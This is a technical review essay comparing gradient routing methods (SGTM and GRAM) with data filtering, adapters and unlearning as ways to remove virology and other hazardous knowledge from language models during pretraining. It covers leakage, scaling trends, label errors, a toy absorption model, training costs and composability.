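Shilov and colleagues studied a narrower question, how much of a routed subject ends up in the core when some of the text on that subject is unlabelled. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so it updated the whole model, as in ordinary training.

To express leakage as an amount of text, they first trained a series of ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each one predicted Spanish. They then took an ablated SGTM model and looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest models in the series. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish:

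$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens giving an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. The ablated model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model trains on unlabelled Spanish as normal text.

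The experiment was repeated at 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, with more data for the larger models. Leakage was lower in the larger models, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. At 64 million parameters, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The removable part was one attention head and 64 MLP units in every block at all four sizes. It made up a smaller share of the larger models, so the improvement didn't come from giving Spanish proportionally more room.

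The trend is encouraging, but it ends at about the model size where GRAM's begins. Spanish is also an easy case, because it shares far fewer words with English than virology does with the rest of biology.

The amount of leaked data can also grow while the leakage rate falls. The largest of these models trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the amount that leaked went down only if the rate fell more than eightfold. In a frontier run with a billion unlabelled tokens of virology, a leakage of 0.7% would be equivalent to training on 7 million of them. Shilov and colleagues argue against filtering by citing research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, which found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If models pick up dangerous knowledge in the same way, the amount that leaks through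 SGTM also matters, even though it is far smaller than with filtering.

### How solid the largest results are

The GRAM trend depends heavily on the two largest sizes, which had one run of each kind, while the smaller sizes had three. The ordinary model's loss sets the scale for the other scores at each size. If its single run at one of the largest sizes went unusually well or badly, the scores there for GRAM, filtering and adapters would all shift together, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

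Between 800 million and 2 billion parameters, the removed score dropped by about 0.06 for all three methods. Between 2 and 5 billion, a similar proportional increase, it dropped by less than 0.02 for all three. The decline may be levelling off, or one of the ordinary runs may have been slightly unusual. One run at each size isn't enough to tell which.

The virology score of 1.51 at 5 billion parameters is an artefact of a change in procedure. At smaller sizes, the ordinary models had mixed batches but GRAM had single-label ones. This hurt GRAM on the retained subjects, so Roland and colleagues compensated by training it on restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion they switched GRAM to mixed batches but kept the extra training. They now think that GRAM would match filtering without the extra training, which would mean a score near 1. The exact figure is also unreliable, because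 it comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the end of the ordinary model's run, where there are no data.

The same change affects the scores on general text. At 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on single-label batches scored 0.95, while one trained on mixed batches scored 1. Some of GRAM's shortfall at the smaller sizes is therefore probably due to the batching rather than the routing. At 5 billion, where every model was trained on mixed batches, GRAM scored 0.04 below the ordinary model and 0.02 below filtering. Part of this shortfall may come from the extra restricted text, which replaced general text.

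The relearning results look better than they are, because the test became much milder, relative to the training data, as the models grew. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens per subject. For the smallest models, this was more than a fifth of all the text on the subject in the training data, and it made the ablated model better at the removed subjects than the ordinary one. For the 5-billion model, it was about 0.2%. The relearned score would have fallen for that reason alone, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker with a larger model would presumably also use more data. The comparison with filtering is not affected, because the filtered models were tested in the same way.

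### Better in relative terms, worse in absolute terms

A compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary model of the same size. But larger models are better overall, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger ablated models are still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than their smaller ones.

The 5-billion-parameter model with its cybersecurity module deleted is almost certainly better at predicting cybersecurity papers than the 800-million-parameter model with nothing deleted. With a removed score of 0.42, the ablated 5-billion model predicts the removed subjects about as well as the ordinary 5-billion model did after training on 42 billion tokens, including about 100 million on each of those subjects. The ordinary 800-million model trained on only 40 million tokens per subject over its entire run, and it has less than a sixth of the parameters.

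Safety depends on the ablated model's absolute capability, because someone trying to make a pathogen cares whether the model can help them, not how it compares with a version they can't use. If a model becomes dangerous at some level of virology knowledge, a developer needs the ablated model to stay below that level, and a falling compute ratio doesn't guarantee that it will. From the smallest GRAM model to the largest, the removed score fell by a factor of 1.7, while training compute rose by a factor of about 10,000.

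The delay from removal can be roughly estimated in compute. If an ablated model improved with compute at the same rate as an ordinary one, a ratio of 0.42 would mean that about 2.4 times the compute makes up for the removal, and the 0.6 estimated for cybersecurity and nuclear physics would mean about 1.7 times. The falling ratios suggest that ablated models improve more slowly than this, so the true factors are probably somewhat higher. Still, each step in the GRAM study increased compute by at least four times.

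Filtered models score the same, so routing does not cause this. A large enough model can infer a lot about virology from the permitted biology, chemistry and medicine in its training data. To lower the absolute level, a developer would have to remove some of those subjects too, which would make the model less useful to people who need them for legitimate work.

However, the average loss may make removal look weaker than it is. Roland and colleagues examined a few short sentences token by token and found that ablation raised the loss mostly on technical terms and hardly changed it on ordinary words. The affected terms included "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, and "fission" and "scission" in one about nuclear fission. They picked these sentences as illustrations, but the pattern is plausible. As with the alien stories, a model could lose nearly all its specialized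 knowledge and still have a fairly good average loss.

Only a test of what the model can do would settle this, such as asking it virology questions or having it look for flaws in software, and neither group ran one. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, a standard benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues rely on loss as a strong predictor of task performance, though they accept that it may be an incomplete measure. Loss is a reasonable choice for comparing methods, but it doesn't establish whether an ablated model is safe to release.

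### The distance to a frontier run

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the largest GRAM model, with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this comes to

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.0 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations.}$$

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Many used considerably less, and the figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post. A reply to the post adds that the largest Claude models may have used more.

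A $10^{26}$-FLOP training run would use about 33,000 times as much compute as the largest GRAM run, and a $10^{25}$-FLOP run about 3,300 times as much. The GRAM models span a factor of about 10,000 in compute, so the trend would have to continue slightly further, on a log scale, than anyone has yet observed it to reach $10^{26}$ FLOPs. With the same architecture and 20 tokens per parameter, the $10^{26}$-FLOP model would have about 900 billion parameters and train on 18 trillion tokens.

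Extrapolating the removed score to $10^{26}$ gives very different results depending on the assumed rate of decline. The score would be about 0.10 if it kept falling at its average rate over the whole study, but about 0.34 at the slower rate between 2 and 5 billion parameters. Both figures include Lisp, so the scores for the dangerous subjects would probably be higher. Roland and colleagues make no such forecast, and they list frontier scale and production use among the things they have not verified.

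Many frontier models are mixture-of-experts models, whereas all the GRAM and SGTM models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole core. In a mixture-of-experts core, the learned router might send virology text to one particular MLP, or expert. Because GRAM lets some restricted text update the core, that expert could then learn virology that remains after the removable part is deleted. This may not happen in practice, but experiments on dense models can't rule it out.

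Frontier developers also often train on more tokens per parameter. The K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 40 per parameter, twice the ratio in the GRAM study. Longer training gives a module more text to absorb with the same number of weights. Once the module is full, the core can learn to reduce the error that remains. Roland and colleagues expect that their methods might diverge from filtering with more restricted data or several passes through it.

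Virology was 0.25% of the general data at every size in the study. At that share, an 18-trillion-token run would need 45 billion tokens of virology, and there may not be that much good text on the subject. A developer would then have to repeat text or accept a smaller share. With a smaller share, the ordinary model would gain less from virology text, and the gap might stop widening.

A GRAM run at full frontier scale that reported only pretraining loss would still leave out much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could finish pretraining with its virology knowledge well confined and then go through months of further training that no published scaling curve covers.

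## Routing when labels are missing or wrong

All of GRAM's scaling results assume that the developer knows what each text is about. Nobody knows this in a frontier run, because there is too much text for people to read. The K2-Horizon flagship, for example, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A language model could label the text, but running a model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training it on that token. Labelling everything with a model as large as the one being trained would therefore add about a third to the run's computation. Developers instead use keyword lists, simple rules and small classifiers, which make mistakes.

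Shilov and colleagues cite a biology classifier that catches 98% of hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. If those rates held over 15.1 trillion tokens, filtering would discard about 680 billion harmless tokens and miss about 11 billion hazardous ones. The classifier must be using a broad definition of hazardous, so most of those 11 billion would be fairly innocuous. But even a small fraction of them would equal the 250 million tokens of virology that the largest GRAM model trained on.

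Labels on whole documents also miss harmful passages inside harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from the little French quoted in some of its English training documents.

A filter has to keep or discard each doubtful text, while SGTM can leave it unlabelled. Whether this is safe depends on how much the core learns from an unlabelled virology paper.

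### Spanish stories with labels removed

Shilov and colleagues tested this on the same English and Spanish stories they used to measure leakage. They trained a model with 64 million parameters for one pass over 1.2 billion tokens, about 60% of them Spanish. In the run with perfect labels, they marked all the Spanish for routing and a quarter of the English as safe, and left the rest of the English unlabelled. In the other runs, they moved a growing share of the Spanish into the unlabelled pool.

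The filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few unlabelled stories got through the filter, while SGTM's improved much more slowly. Whenever any labels were missing, the ablated SGTM model was worse at Spanish than both the filtered model and a model trained with the 2024 method.

When 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, a model trained with SGTM ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. But its English was also worse, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. A generally weaker model would also be worse at Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM and filtered models at points in training where their English was equally good, and the SGTM model was still worse at Spanish.

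They also simulated false alarms by marking some English stories for routing. Across most combinations of errors, SGTM was worse than filtering at English, and the gap was widest when the classifier was good. SGTM's advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish stories. Filtering matched SGTM only when the classifier caught all of them.

When harmless text is wrongly flagged and routed only to the removable part of the model, what the model learned from it is lost at ablation, much as if a filter had discarded the text. If more than half of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, a developer would probably do better to route only those flagged with the most confidence and leave the doubtful ones unlabelled. This approach relies more on the model's ability to sort unlabelled text by itself.

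### Biology in Wikipedia

The label errors in the stories are artificial. Shilov and colleagues trained their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model on 3.7 billion tokens, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, but an article labeled as medicine can also contain a lot of biology.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would have produced the same loss. Lower is better for biology, and higher is better for the neighbouring subjects.

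| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% |
| SGTM, after ablation | 1% | 62% |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it lost a little general knowledge. It also had higher biology loss when Shilov and colleagues compared the models at equal loss on the other subjects. The increase was spread over many biology tokens, so a few extreme failures don't explain it. The pattern was the same when the researchers removed military topics instead.

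It is less clear that SGTM did better because it handled hidden biology. If the weakly filtered model had learned most of its biology from medicine and chemistry articles, removing them should have greatly weakened its knowledge of biology. The strict filter removed them, but the figure fell only from 5% to 4%. SGTM's 1% must therefore have another cause, such as biology scattered through the remaining articles or damage from the ablation itself.

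There is some evidence of damage, because when Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology, SGTM's loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's and then followed the same path. They take this to mean ablation removed some knowledge only superficially. The 1% figure is also an extrapolation, because the smallest model behind the conversion used nearly 2% of the largest one's compute. The experiment is good evidence that SGTM works with an ordinary, imperfect classifier, but weaker evidence that it removes more knowledge than filtering does.

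### GRAM with half the labels

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of a 400-million-parameter model's training data. Filtering and the low-rank adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained all its weights on it.

With all the modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99. In the scaling study, a model of this size filtered with complete labels scored 0.50 on the removed subjects. That average left out virology, which is probably harder to remove, so GRAM seems to have lost fairly little from the missing labels.

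To get good results, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%, and the core MLP to 95%. They don't explain why this was necessary. One plausible reason is that every module trained on all of the unlabelled half, which contained about 100 times as much general text as restricted text. A large module could have learned general knowledge that the model would then lose when the module was ablated.

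The test's settings favoured GRAM by repeating restricted text three or four times, so the modules probably trained on several times as much labelled as unlabelled text about their subjects. The result shows that GRAM can work with many labels missing. But a classifier that misses half of the hazardous text is much worse than the one that misses 2%, so GRAM's advantage over filtering with a good classifier would presumably be smaller.

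### Absorption in a model with two weights

The usual explanation for these results is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues proposed. On this account, unlabelled examples of the routed subject mainly update the removable part of the model, because that part's features already help to predict those examples and leave less error for the core to correct.

A model with one core weight $c$ and one removable weight $r$ is enough to see how this works. Let the prediction be $(c + r)\,x$, with input $x = 1$ and target 1, and let the loss be

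$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c + r - 1)^2.$$

Both weights have the same gradient, $c + r - 1$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves every weight it can update by half the remaining error.

Both weights start at 0. Labelled examples update only $r$, and three of them raise it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, which leaves the prediction 0.125 too low. An unlabelled example updates both weights, so each gains 0.0625 and the prediction becomes exactly right. After ablation, the core predicts 0.0625. Without the three labelled steps, the error on the unlabelled example would have been 1, and the core would have gained 0.5, eight times as much.

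A filtered model has no removable weight, so if it kept training on unlabelled examples, its core would keep learning from them until it reached 1. Routing helps because the removable part has already learned most of what can be learned from them.

The removable part must be switched on for this to happen. Cloud and colleagues' tests of DEMix, which runs only one domain's MLP at a time, support this. The forest MLP could not help predict unlabelled forest stories. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest MLP made the model better at forest stories, because the other MLP had learned about forests from the unlabelled ones and had trained on far more text.

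Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that a model has no pressure to store dangerous knowledge a second time if it can use the copy in the removable part. A commenter on the post called this the main crux. In the two-weight model, the claim is nearly right, but some pressure remains until the error reaches zero. The order of the data also matters, because an unlabelled example that arrives before the removable part has learned anything teaches the core 0.5, and no later labelled example removes that. A developer could reduce this early leakage by starting with text whose labels are certain.

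### Smaller updates or a smaller share

In the two-weight model, the core learns much less with routing, but it still gets half of each unlabelled update, which totals 0.125 after routing and 1 without it. The model therefore explains why the core's updates get smaller, but it doesn't show unlabelled examples updating mainly the removable part.

The core can get a smaller share of the update in a network with more layers, where the gradient of one weight depends on the size of others. Suppose each part has an input weight $a$ and an output weight $b$, so that the prediction is $a_c b_c + a_r b_r$. If labelled training has raised the removable weights to 0.9 while the core's are still at 0.1, the prediction is 0.82 and the error is 0.18. At the same learning rate, an unlabelled example moves each removable weight by 0.081 and each core weight by 0.009. The part that already has a strong feature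 gets most of the update, which makes it more specialized.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which applies routing to models that are already trained, uses "inoculation" to mean that routing makes the core's updates smaller. It reserves "absorption" for when the core gets a smaller share of the update than the removable part. One would test for inoculation by comparing the core's updates with those in a similar model trained without routing, and for absorption by comparing the core's updates with the removable part's on the same unlabelled example.

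Shilov and colleagues made the second comparison on a model trained on the bilingual stories. They ran test stories through it with no masking and measured each part's gradient norm relative to its weight norm, $\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable part than in the core, and English stories did the opposite. This supports the idea that the core gets a smaller share of the gradient from Spanish stories.

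The measurement has some weaknesses. The model was trained with perfect labels, so masking had already enforced the separation on every Spanish story. The result shows how a separated model would treat an unlabelled story, but not whether the separation forms when labels are missing throughout training. The core's relative gradients were also almost as large for Spanish as for English. Because the core has far more weights, a similar relative gradient means a much larger total change. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates, which they didn't measure, may matter as well as their size.

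*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* mentions exploratory runs on small reinforcement learning tasks in which the gradients of the two parts did not separate strongly. The paper gives no details, and the setting is very different from pretraining, but the observation suggests that routing can work without a large shift in the share.

The paper also compares routing with a simpler procedure in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the removable part on labelled examples, freezes it, and then trains the rest on everything else. Routing worked better, and the paper concludes that the smaller updates produced by a fixed adapter do not fully explain routing's advantage. That is reasonable, but the two-weight model would also predict this result without any change in the share. The core has to make up the whole remaining 0.125 if $r$ is frozen at 0.875, but only half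 of it if $r$ keeps learning.

There is much better evidence that routing tolerates missing labels than there is about why. Roland and colleagues likewise say that nobody has directly tested the absorption explanation for GRAM. The mechanism matters in practice because smaller updates alone would not protect the core from examples that the removable part predicts badly, whereas giving the core a smaller share of each update would, as long as those examples activate the removable part's features.

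### Filtering token by token

Rathi and Radford argue that developers can also deal with bad labels by filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that a medical sentence can be removed while the rest of the article stays. They tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

They got the labels with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can roughly describe. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with related neighbouring tokens, and trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels. The filter either leaves out the loss on medical tokens but lets the model read them as context, or replaces them with a placeholder.

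Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the filtered tokens left a model no better at medical text than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Like Shilov and colleagues' percentages, these figures can't be compared directly with GRAM's ratios.

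Token filtering is also sensitive to bad labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They propose lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removes nearly everything medical, along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can then learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the trade-off from stricter filtering improved as the models grew, although each model was worse overall than with a looser filter.

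This is a serious alternative to routing, because it needs no removable part and never trains the core on the text it catches. But the evidence for it is narrower than the claim that bad classifiers can make good filters. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, not of one trained on the flipped labels. A lower threshold helps only if the classifier scores hazardous text at least somewhat higher than most harmless text. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that get through.

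Token labels could help routing too. Cloud and colleagues routed by token in 2024, but SGTM and GRAM use one label for each text. With token labels, a virology paragraph in a history article could update the removable part of the model while the rest of the article updated the core. SGTM would need a separate backward pass for each kind of token, because it masks gradients only after summing them over the whole text.

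### Errors that are not random

In the bilingual stories and the GRAM test, which texts lacked labels had little to do with their content. The unlabelled Spanish resembled the labelled Spanish, so what the removable part learned from one applied to the other. Real classifiers, however, tend to miss particular kinds of text. One trained on scientific papers might miss a laboratory procedure described in a forum post, in code, or in a language that was rare in its training data.

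The two-weight model can be extended to cover this. Give each text several features, with one core weight and one removable weight for each, and let $s$ be the similarity between the missed text and the labelled texts, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. After the same three labelled steps, the removable part predicts only $0.875\,s$ of the target. One unlabelled step then teaches the core

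$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.875\,s).$$

With $s = 1$ this is 0.0625, as before. With $s = 0.5$ it is about 0.28, and with $s = 0$ it is 0.5, the same as without any routing. A larger share for the removable part wouldn't help much at low similarity, because text that doesn't activate that part's features produces little gradient there. The core would end up with the knowledge the classifier was worst at recognizing, which could include new techniques that few papers describe.

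Several results suggest that related texts often have enough in common for routing some of them to affect the rest. Routing only "California" also affected Oregon and Texas, and routing 20 virology words affected the prediction of other words in virology papers. In reinforcement learning, routing has worked in some tasks with monitors that were deliberately given blind spots. But the states are closely related topics, and the virology effect was small. In these pretraining comparisons, only the Wikipedia labels contained a real classifier's errors, and the same classifier chose the biology articles for the test. The test would therefore have missed any kind of biology that the classifier consistently missed.

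A developer could test this fairly simply by leaving every text about one family of viruses unlabelled, routing the rest of virology, and evaluating the ablated model on that family alone. If it scored about the same as a model that had never seen those texts, absorption would extend to things the classifier doesn't recognize. If it scored about the same as an ordinary model, routing would offer little protection against the classifier's blind spots, even if it handled randomly missing labels well.

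## What a routed frontier run would cost, and the cheaper alternatives

A developer has to apply routing during pretraining, the most expensive stage of making a model. Most of the added costs are a few percent each, but that is a lot of computation in a frontier run, and a developer who gets a setting wrong can't easily start again. Low-rank adapters on a filtered model avoid most of these costs, and they performed about as well as GRAM throughout the scaling study.

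### Slower learning

An ordinary model could have reached the same general-knowledge loss as the ablated SGTM Wikipedia model with 5% or 6% less compute (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). In a run of $10^{26}$ operations, 6% is $6 \times 10^{24}$, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest GRAM run. If pretraining took three months, the extra 6% would add five or six days.

The gap is wider in comparison with filtering. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they saw more text on other subjects in place of the removed biology. On general knowledge, the weakly filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with 10% more compute, and the strictly filtered model matched one trained with 15% more. But the weak filter removed only 3.7% of the tokens, and the extra text alone wouldn't explain a 10% gain. The conversion from loss to compute is evidently rough,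 so the 6% is probably accurate only to within a few percentage points.

GRAM's cost is easier to trace. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million weights, so a token takes about 6% more computation when a module is on. Roland and colleagues wanted every method to use the same total compute, so they shortened GRAM's training by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{L_{\text{base}}\,P_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{core}}\,P_{\text{core}} + L_{\text{aux}}\,(P_{\text{core}} + P_{\text{aux}})}$$

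where each $L$ is a number of tokens and each $P$ a number of weights. $L_{\text{core}}$ counts the tokens that run through the core alone, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ those that run with a module on. With the settings they used, a module was on for a little under a quarter of the tokens, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.99.

The repeated restricted text also displaced about 2% of the general text. In total, GRAM trained on 3% to 4% less general text than the ordinary model, and it scored 0.96 on general text. The missing text could explain most of the shortfall, even before counting the effect of single-label batches. In a single run at 200 million parameters, with mixed batches and no repetition of restricted text, GRAM scored 0.99. This suggests that routing itself lowers GRAM's score by only about 1% and that the rest of the shortfall came from choices a developer could make differently.

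### Extra weights and labelled batches

SGTM adds no weights. GRAM's four modules add 197 million weights to the 800-million-parameter model, or about 25%, and 1.4 billion to the 5-billion-parameter model, or 28%. At 28%, a 900-billion-parameter model would need around 250 billion extra weights.

All of these take up memory during training, along with a gradient for each weight and the two running averages that AdamW keeps. Using a separate optimizer for each module adds little memory, since each optimizer tracks only its own module's weights. But each module is used in only about 5% of the batches, so most of this memory goes unused most of the time.

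The training code also needs the label of every piece of text so that it can choose which weights to run and update. The simplest method is to sort the text into single-label batches, but this harms the model even without routing. At 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on sorted batches scored only 0.76 on the restricted subjects, against 1 with mixed batches. Roland and colleagues say that the damage grows with batch size, which is largest for the biggest models. A frontier developer would almost certainly need mixed batches and the detached copies of modules that make them possible.

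Mixed batches may slow training on a large cluster. Thousands of chips process different pieces of a batch at the same time, then wait for one another before combining their gradients. A piece that runs a module takes longer, and a large batch will nearly always contain some of these. Unless the developer balances the work between chips, every step could take about 6% longer, even though total computation rises by only 1% or 2%. This is an inference from how large training runs usually work. Roland and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model on eight chips and say only that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity.

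### Settings that a developer can choose only once

Before a GRAM run starts, the developer must choose the restricted subjects, the module size, the auxiliary spread, the core robustness and an auxiliary factor for each subject. Small experiments can guide these choices, but the best values may change with model size or with how the training code handles batches.

In the largest GRAM run, Roland and colleagues switched to mixed batches but kept an auxiliary factor chosen for single-label batches, which inflated the virology score to 1.51. They have not published a corrected run, and their graph shows only their guess of the true value, as a dotted line.

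The mistake was fairly harmless, because it made the model too good at a subject it was supposed to keep. The core also trained on three or four times as much restricted text as it needed to, but this didn't visibly weaken the removal. Setting the auxiliary spread too high could do more damage, as the sweep on the children's stories showed, because deleting the modules can't remove what the core has learned.

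Module size is just as hard to set in advance. Modules at 10% of the ordinary MLP's width worked well with complete labels, but they had to be one-eighth that size in the half-labelled test. A frontier run would fall between those two cases, and nobody has published a rule for choosing the size.

A developer could limit the risk by switching the modules off at regular checkpoints and testing what the core knows. If the core was learning too much virology, the developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings, losing weeks of training at worst rather than the whole run. These tests wouldn't catch a mistake that shows up only after post-training.

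### Serving several profiles from one model

One training run can serve customers with different permissions, which is the reason to accept these costs. Roland and colleagues tested profiles separately and don't describe a system for serving them, so the practical consequences have to be inferred from the design.

The simplest arrangement would be to give each profile its own servers, with the unwanted modules deleted. The public version would then cost no more to run than an ordinary model, because GRAM's core is the same size. Turning on one module would add about 6% to the computation per token, and turning on all four would add about 25%. Someone who broke into the public servers couldn't recover the virology module, because those servers wouldn't contain it. But a profile with few users would leave expensive hardware idle for much of the day.

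Alternatively, every server could hold all the modules and set the switches for each request. Servers already process requests in batches to use their chips efficiently, so they could run the core on a whole batch at once, then run each module only for the customers allowed to use it. Companies serve many adapters on one shared model similarly. But the restriction would then be an ordinary software permission. A bug in the code that sets the switches could give the wrong customer access to the virology module, and a thief who copied the weights would get every module.

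Servers commonly save the intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a long set of instructions that many requests share, so that they can reuse them. Turning on the virology module would change these results, because the module adds to the running vector at every layer, so each profile would need its own saved copy. A developer would probably also have to repeat its safety tests for every profile it offered.

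These costs limit how many profiles anyone is likely to want. Nardo lists 16 categories of dangerous knowledge and correctly calculates that filtering would need 65,536 training runs to cover every combination. But a company with one public version and three or four restricted ones would need only four or five runs.

### Four alternatives on the same data

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four other methods at 800 million parameters. They used five profiles, one with no restricted subjects and four with one restricted subject each. The scores are compute ratios averaged over the profiles. Training compute and stored weights are relative to one ordinary model.

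| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Training compute | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 | about 1.25 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1 | about 1.25 |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1 | 5 |

Filtering was the reference for removal, but it needed five training runs. The filtered models' low score on the subjects they kept doesn't mean that GRAM teaches those subjects better. Both methods used single-label batches, but the filtered models trained on the restricted text only once, while GRAM repeated it. Roland and colleagues also suggest that GRAM gained from training on all four subjects, since learning one can help with another.

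The unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains an ordinary finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when given restricted text. It had the lowest score on the removed subjects, but brief fine-tuning raised that score from 0.46 to 0.91. Its general score also varied between runs, with a 90% confidence interval of ±0.17. Each profile took 2,000 extra training steps and produced a separate model.

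The fourth alternative was to train a filtered model, make a full copy for each restricted subject and fine-tune all the weights of each copy. Roland and colleagues found that this performed about as well as GRAM and the adapters. But like filtering, it requires serving five complete models, which is wasteful if some have few users.

### The case for adapters

In this experiment, the adapters matched GRAM on general text and on the subjects kept, where the differences are too small to be meaningful, and they were slightly better at removal. The removed subjects scored 0.51 with the adapters and 0.54 with GRAM, a difference larger than the confidence interval on either score. Scores on those subjects also stayed lower than GRAM's after relearning.

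Roland and colleagues said in an earlier abstract, when their largest model had 2 billion parameters, that their method preserved capabilities better than adapters. The July 2026 paper describes the two as comparable in the main experiment, and the project page calls adapters with an optimized data mix a strong baseline. Better tuning of the adapters probably closed the gap.

Adapters require much less of a frontier developer. Pretraining is ordinary except that some text is left out, and Shilov and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly filter their data already. The public version is the filtered model, which has never trained on text labelled as virology, so its ignorance of the subject doesn't depend on whether routing worked. GRAM's core, by contrast, learned directly from about half of the batches of restricted text.

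Mistakes also take little compute to fix. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the virology adapter trained on about 40 million tokens of virology and the same amount of general text. That is about 0.5% of the tokens in the whole run, so a developer could try dozens of settings with less compute than retraining the model would take. With GRAM, changing the auxiliary spread means repeating the pretraining run.

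Before pretraining starts, the developer still has to decide which text to leave out. If half of the virology text gets through the filter, the adapter can't remove what the base model learns from it. This is why GRAM did much better than adapters in the half-labelled test, one of the two tests where it had a clear advantage.

### Switching on several subjects at once

The other test checked composability, which is whether modules trained separately still work when they are turned on together. Four modules give 16 profiles only if they are composable. Otherwise, one run gives five, and a laboratory that needed both virology and cybersecurity would have to switch between two versions of the model.

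In the 800-million-parameter test, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with all four modules on to a model with all four adapters added together. GRAM's lead extended to cybersecurity and nuclear physics but not to Lisp.

| All four subjects on | General text | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Adapters | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

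With only its own module on, a subject scored 0.97 on average with GRAM and 0.98 with the adapters. With all four modules on, the averages fell to 0.93 and 0.81. GRAM clearly lost less, though its scores still dropped, especially on general text. The published scores cover six of the 16 profiles and leave out every combination of two or three subjects. Those combinations are probably easier than having all four on, but customers would be most likely to ask for them.

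One possible explanation for the difference is the way the parts fit together inside a layer. Each adapter changes both matrices of the MLP. If adapter $a$ adds $D_a$ to the first matrix and $E_a$ to the second, and adapter $b$ does the same, the layer computes

$$(W_2 + E_a + E_b)\,\sigma\big((W_1 + D_a + D_b)\,x\big).$$

$E_b$ now acts on hidden units that $D_a$ has changed, which never happened while either adapter was training. GRAM's modules run in parallel and the layer sums their outputs, so they can't affect each other until the next layer.

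Another possibility is that the adapters have learned some of the same things. Three of the four subjects consist of scientific papers. If each of those adapters makes much the same adjustment for scientific writing, adding them together applies it three times. GRAM's core also trains on the restricted text, so it can learn the common part once and leave less of it to the modules. Roland and colleagues trained a version of GRAM with adapters as its modules, at 100 million parameters, but they don't report testing it with all the modules switched on, which would help to separate the two explanations.

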